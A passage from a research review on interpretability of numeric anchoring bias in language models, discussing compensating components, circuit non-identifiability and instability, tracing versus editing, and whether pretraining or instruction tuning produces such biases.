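λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when the signal takes the value it would have for the opposite statement. Most components' contributions followed a straight line as λ changed, whereas a backup that waits for a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level, and then jump. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The 52 components with negative slopes are counterweights, which oppose the signal in a normal run and oppose it less as it weakens. All 81 had links to words like "true" and "false", so the count doesn't measure how common counterweights are in a whole network. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a line, and all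 seven were counterweights.

Whether a head is a counterweight or a dormant backup affects what a ranking of edges can find in anchoring. A counterweight is already active when the model reads "The slot machine stopped on 49", so a gradient could detect it as a connection that works against the anchor, whereas a dormant backup would score close to zero and be left out of the circuit. Judging by Gong and colleagues' 58%, these rankings miss many such heads in practice, whichever account is right.

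Layers also partly undo each other's changes without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the hidden state in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer on average partly reversed what the previous layer had added, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. Numbers were among the tokens with the most reversals in Llama 3.1 8B. A token such as "26" averaged more than 11 reversals, while a word such as "innovation" averaged fewer than 8.

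If anchors behave like other numbers, one layer may write information about the 49 that the next layer partly removes. Owusu and colleagues ignored the signs of the edge scores when they calculated each layer's share, so both layers would appear to carry the anchor, even if little of it reached the answer. Such reversals are strongest in the first two thirds of each network, so ignoring the signs could inflate the shares of early and middle layers. Nobody has yet measured this effect on anchored prompts.

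### What compensation does to the anchoring results

Compensation mostly weakens evidence that a component does not matter. Huang and colleagues found that restoring blocks at the anchor's tokens had little effect after the middle of Llama. But later components can offset a restored activation as well as a removed one, so the low scores may understate the effect of some blocks. Their positive finding is safer, because if restoring an early activation changes the answer despite any later compensation, the model does use that activation.

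In defence of circuit studies, Rushing and Nanda point out that they only have to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so even a large proportional underestimate rarely changes which ones stand out. The exceptions are borderline components and tasks where the repair is complete. Redundancy can be a case of complete repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that copying in one component's activation can be enough to flip a decision even though removing any single component never does.

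Owusu and colleagues' test of faithfulness avoids the problem only by making compensation impossible. They fixed every edge outside the circuit at its value from the anchored run, so those edges could not respond to changes in the circuit. Under that condition, they found that 5% of the edges recover most of the anchor's effect in most settings. But if a developer removed the anchor's influence from the same edges in a working model, all the other edges could respond, and some of the bias might return.

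### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even if nothing compensates and a circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, other circuits may reproduce it too. Hanna and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for large models, where no one can check every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore used networks small enough that they could check every circuit.

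Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these subnetworks as logic gates. XOR can be built, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". On average, about 536 readings were consistent with a subnetwork's activations. The researchers therefore couldn't establish which part of the network did the calculation or which calculation it did.

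They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. This test is stricter because the match has to hold when a researcher changes the network's internal values. They tried two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the improvement levelled off after four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than a network that learns only XOR.

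One can fairly object that these are toy networks. Many of the 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, since the network has only six hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear with size. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

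Owusu and colleagues say that the structure shared by low and high anchors suggests "a shared anchor-sensitive pathway". Non-identifiability weakens the inference that a set of edges that can produce anchoring is the pathway the model actually uses. It also limits what we can tell about whether models copy the anchor or shift gradually towards it, since even an agreed set of edges might be compatible with both accounts.

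How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the behaviour. A developer who wants to reduce anchoring could therefore use any circuit that works on new questions. Such a circuit isn't enough for a researcher who wants to know why the model anchors, because two circuits that predict the same answers may imply different causes.

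### Another sample, another circuit

Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, and real studies also have limited samples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much a limited sample affects the edge-scoring methods used on anchoring in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks, such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject.

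In exact calculations for every edge in GPT-2 Small, without gradient approximation, an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. This variation comes from the model itself, so a better method would not remove it. With scores from a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit using each. Across models and tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. Two circuits of the same size with that similarity share about 72% of their edges.

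Owusu and colleagues' circuits for low and high anchors overlapped about as much as their circuits for a model before and after tuning (64–71%). If anchoring circuits are as unstable as those Méloux and colleagues found, resampling the 100 questions could produce differences nearly as large as these. The finding that tuning changes which edges matter would then need better evidence. The case that low and high anchors share a pathway would be slightly stronger, because chance could explain most of the difference between their circuits.

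The comparison is only suggestive. The circuits whose sizes Méloux and colleagues report for the tuned Llama had 3 to 33 edges, while the anchoring circuits have tens of thousands. Changing a few edges near the cut-off greatly alters a circuit of ten edges, but perhaps not one of 47,000. Some of the small circuits also matched the full model poorly. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, they gave a different answer from the full model at least 69% of the time, and it isn't surprising that such poor circuits are unstable.

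The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. On a task where the tuned Llama had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings selected 28 edges and another selected 10, with only three edges in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. We would expect this if the behaviour doesn't determine the circuit, but Méloux and colleagues caution that instability alone doesn't prove it, since sampling noise and approximation errors can also cause instability.

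Researchers also choose how to overwrite the edges outside a circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that this choice partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

The benchmark *MIB* answers part of this criticism by comparing methods on common tasks, and Mueller and colleagues report that its results support the value of attribution methods. The rankings do find edges that matter, but a good average benchmark score doesn't show that the same edges would rank highest with a different hundred questions.

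Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard similarity over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. Owusu and colleagues could calculate this average with their existing data. They should resample whole questions, keeping each question's four rotations together, because four orderings of the same options are not independent observations.

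The depth profiles are probably more reliable than the lists of edges, because adding up thousands of scores averages out much of the noise. The close match between the low-anchor and high-anchor profiles is only weak support for this, because both come from the same questions. The contrast between Qwen and Llama also supports this, because it held in both the base and the tuned versions.

### The traced layer may not be the one to change

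Even a stable and correct trace shows only where a signal passes, and a developer who wants to weaken the signal needs to know where a change would work best. Hase and colleagues' experiment on GPT-J, which found almost no relation between the two locations, is the main evidence that they can differ.

Hase and colleagues restored hidden states in windows of five layers and took the largest effect over all the tokens as a layer's tracing effect. They scored each edit, which was meant to make the model assert something false, by how far it raised the false answer's probability:

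rewrite score = (new probability of false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If an edit raised the false answer from 2% to 95%, its score would be 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. They then compared the two measures fact by fact, which earlier studies had not done. Averages over many facts can make tracing and editing appear to agree even when a trace does not help identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

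The main editing method's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This leaves little variation for a trace to predict, so the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against tracing than it first appears, though they found similar results with other editing methods. If an edit succeeds in nearly any layer, its success in the traced layer also doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there.

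They also tried to make the two tasks more alike. In a variant called Fact Forcing, they kept the noise that causal tracing adds to the subject and edited the weights so that the model still gave the correct answer, which is close to what restoring an activation does. Tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

Later work suggests why tracing and editing can disagree. Méloux and colleagues, in their paper on identifiability, recount a dispute that began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and control the model. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. They suggest this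 is why researchers often have to amplify a feature enormously before it changes a model's behaviour. The next layer could counteract a correction for anchoring in the same way.

Owusu and colleagues infer from the transfer between low and high anchors that developers may not need a separate remedy for each. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but neither the transfer nor the depth profile shows where to apply the remedy. Their account of which edges carry the signal doesn't depend on this.

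Localization may predict where to intervene better for anchoring than for editing facts. The aim would be to block a signal while the model reads a prompt, which is closer to Fact Forcing than to replacing a stored fact. A researcher could test this by weakening the anchor's signal by the same amount in each layer in turn, and checking whether the expected-value shift falls most when the weakened layer is one with the highest edge scores.

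### Swapping the instruction data

These methods all examine a finished network, so they can't show which stage of training produced a bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to find out by changing the training.

In a design they call cross-tuning, they trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the instruction datasets associated with the models' tuned versions, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds. If a bias comes from the instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should resemble each other, and if it comes from pretraining, models with the same base should.

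They represented each model by its scores on 32 cognitive biases, then grouped the models by base model and by instruction data. They compared the groupings using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random grouping. The base model therefore matters more, although 0.104 still indicates loose groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned.

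Anchoring was one of the 32 biases. In one scenario, a quality manager has to decide what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The control prompt contains a request for the allocation. The anchored prompt uses comparison-question anchoring, putting the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" before that request. The score is the change towards the anchor divided by the larger of the two answers, so a model whose answer rose from 50% to 60% would score 0.17.

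Itzhak and colleagues draw their conclusion from all the biases together, but they give the anchoring scores for every run in an appendix. The last column shows the original model that its developers fully tuned on the same kind of data.

| Base model | Instruction data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Original tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 | – |
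| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.01 | – |
| T5-11B | Flan | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The average anchoring score is 0.06 for the six OLMo runs and 0.17 for the six T5 runs. Grouping the runs by instruction data instead gives an average of 0.115 for both Tulu-2 and Flan. So anchoring appears to depend on the base model, as the biases did overall. The evidence is weak, though. The three T5 runs trained on Tulu-2 differ only in random seed, yet one shows no anchoring and the other two have high scores. A t-test comparing the six OLMo scores with the six T5 scores gives a p-value of about 0.08.

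The tuning method may also exaggerate the base model's influence. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could preserve more of the base model's behaviour. The original T5 model, which was fully tuned on Flan, scored 0.33, well above all three corresponding LoRA runs. The Llama and Mistral models were also fully tuned, so LoRA can't explain the general pattern, but it could have hidden part of tuning's effect on anchoring.

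"Pretraining" is a broad label here too, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. Cross-tuning can show that a bias follows the base model, but not which of these differences is responsible. The result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' claim that models inherit cognitive biases from human-like features of their training text, but also with a cause in the architecture.

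### Evidence that tuning matters more

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about related biases. It examined seven kinds of prompt cue that can sway a model, including a suggested answer. Base models almost never changed their answers to follow the cue. They contained only a weak version of the internal direction associated with these biases, and alignment tuning made it three to five times as strong.

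This need not contradict the finding that base Qwen and Llama models anchor. Counting changed answers misses shifts too small to alter the model's first choice, whereas Owusu and colleagues measured logits and probabilities, which can reveal such shifts. The cues also differ, because a suggested answer is more like the earlier judgements that sway a model acting as a judge than like a number from a slot machine. Perhaps tuning teaches models to defer to other people's suggestions, while irrelevant numbers already affect them after pretraining.

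The same study illustrates a problem with comparing base and tuned models. Alibaba used instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to generate some of it. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B therefore learned partly from the output of tuned models, so its anchoring is weaker evidence that the bias arises before instruction tuning. However, the base Llama anchors too, so Owusu and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on Qwen alone.

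Anchoring is common to models with quite different training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from four training pipelines for six biases. All seven showed anchoring in the same direction as people do, while four of the other five biases ran opposite to the human direction in every model. A quirk of one company's instruction data is therefore an unlikely cause of anchoring, and a better candidate is something the pipelines share, such as large amounts of web text or the task of predicting the next token.

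### What checkpoints and training examples could add

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Patrawala and colleagues used seven from each of three OLMo models to find out when layers start to correct one another. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through pretraining. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, then grew stronger and spread. This timing ruled out the architecture alone and instruction tuning as the source of the pattern, which no analysis of the finished model could have done.

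A researcher could use the same approach for anchoring by giving every checkpoint the slot-machine questions and their control prompts, then plotting the expected-value shift over training. Early checkpoints have learned few answers and assign low confidence to almost all outputs, so their probabilities would move easily for that reason alone. The researcher would therefore also need to measure logits and compare checkpoints on questions where they are equally confident. Measuring contextual entrainment at each checkpoint would help too. If models copied words from the prompt long before they anchored on numbers, copying could not be the whole explanation.

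Checkpoints would show when anchoring appears, but not which text causes it. To find that text, Itzhak and colleagues suggest instance attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. It could rank the examples that most raise the logit of "49" after the slot-machine sentence. If the top examples were passages in which people estimate a quantity from a reference figure, this would support the idea that models learn anchoring from human judgements. If they were mostly tables and repeated figures, this would suggest a general tendency to reuse numbers.

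These rankings are also estimates, so the final test would be to train one model with those passages and another without. Itzhak and colleagues ruled out pretraining from scratch because of the cost, but the test may not need models of 7 or 11 billion parameters. On SynAnchors, the two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, were the most susceptible to irrelevant numbers.
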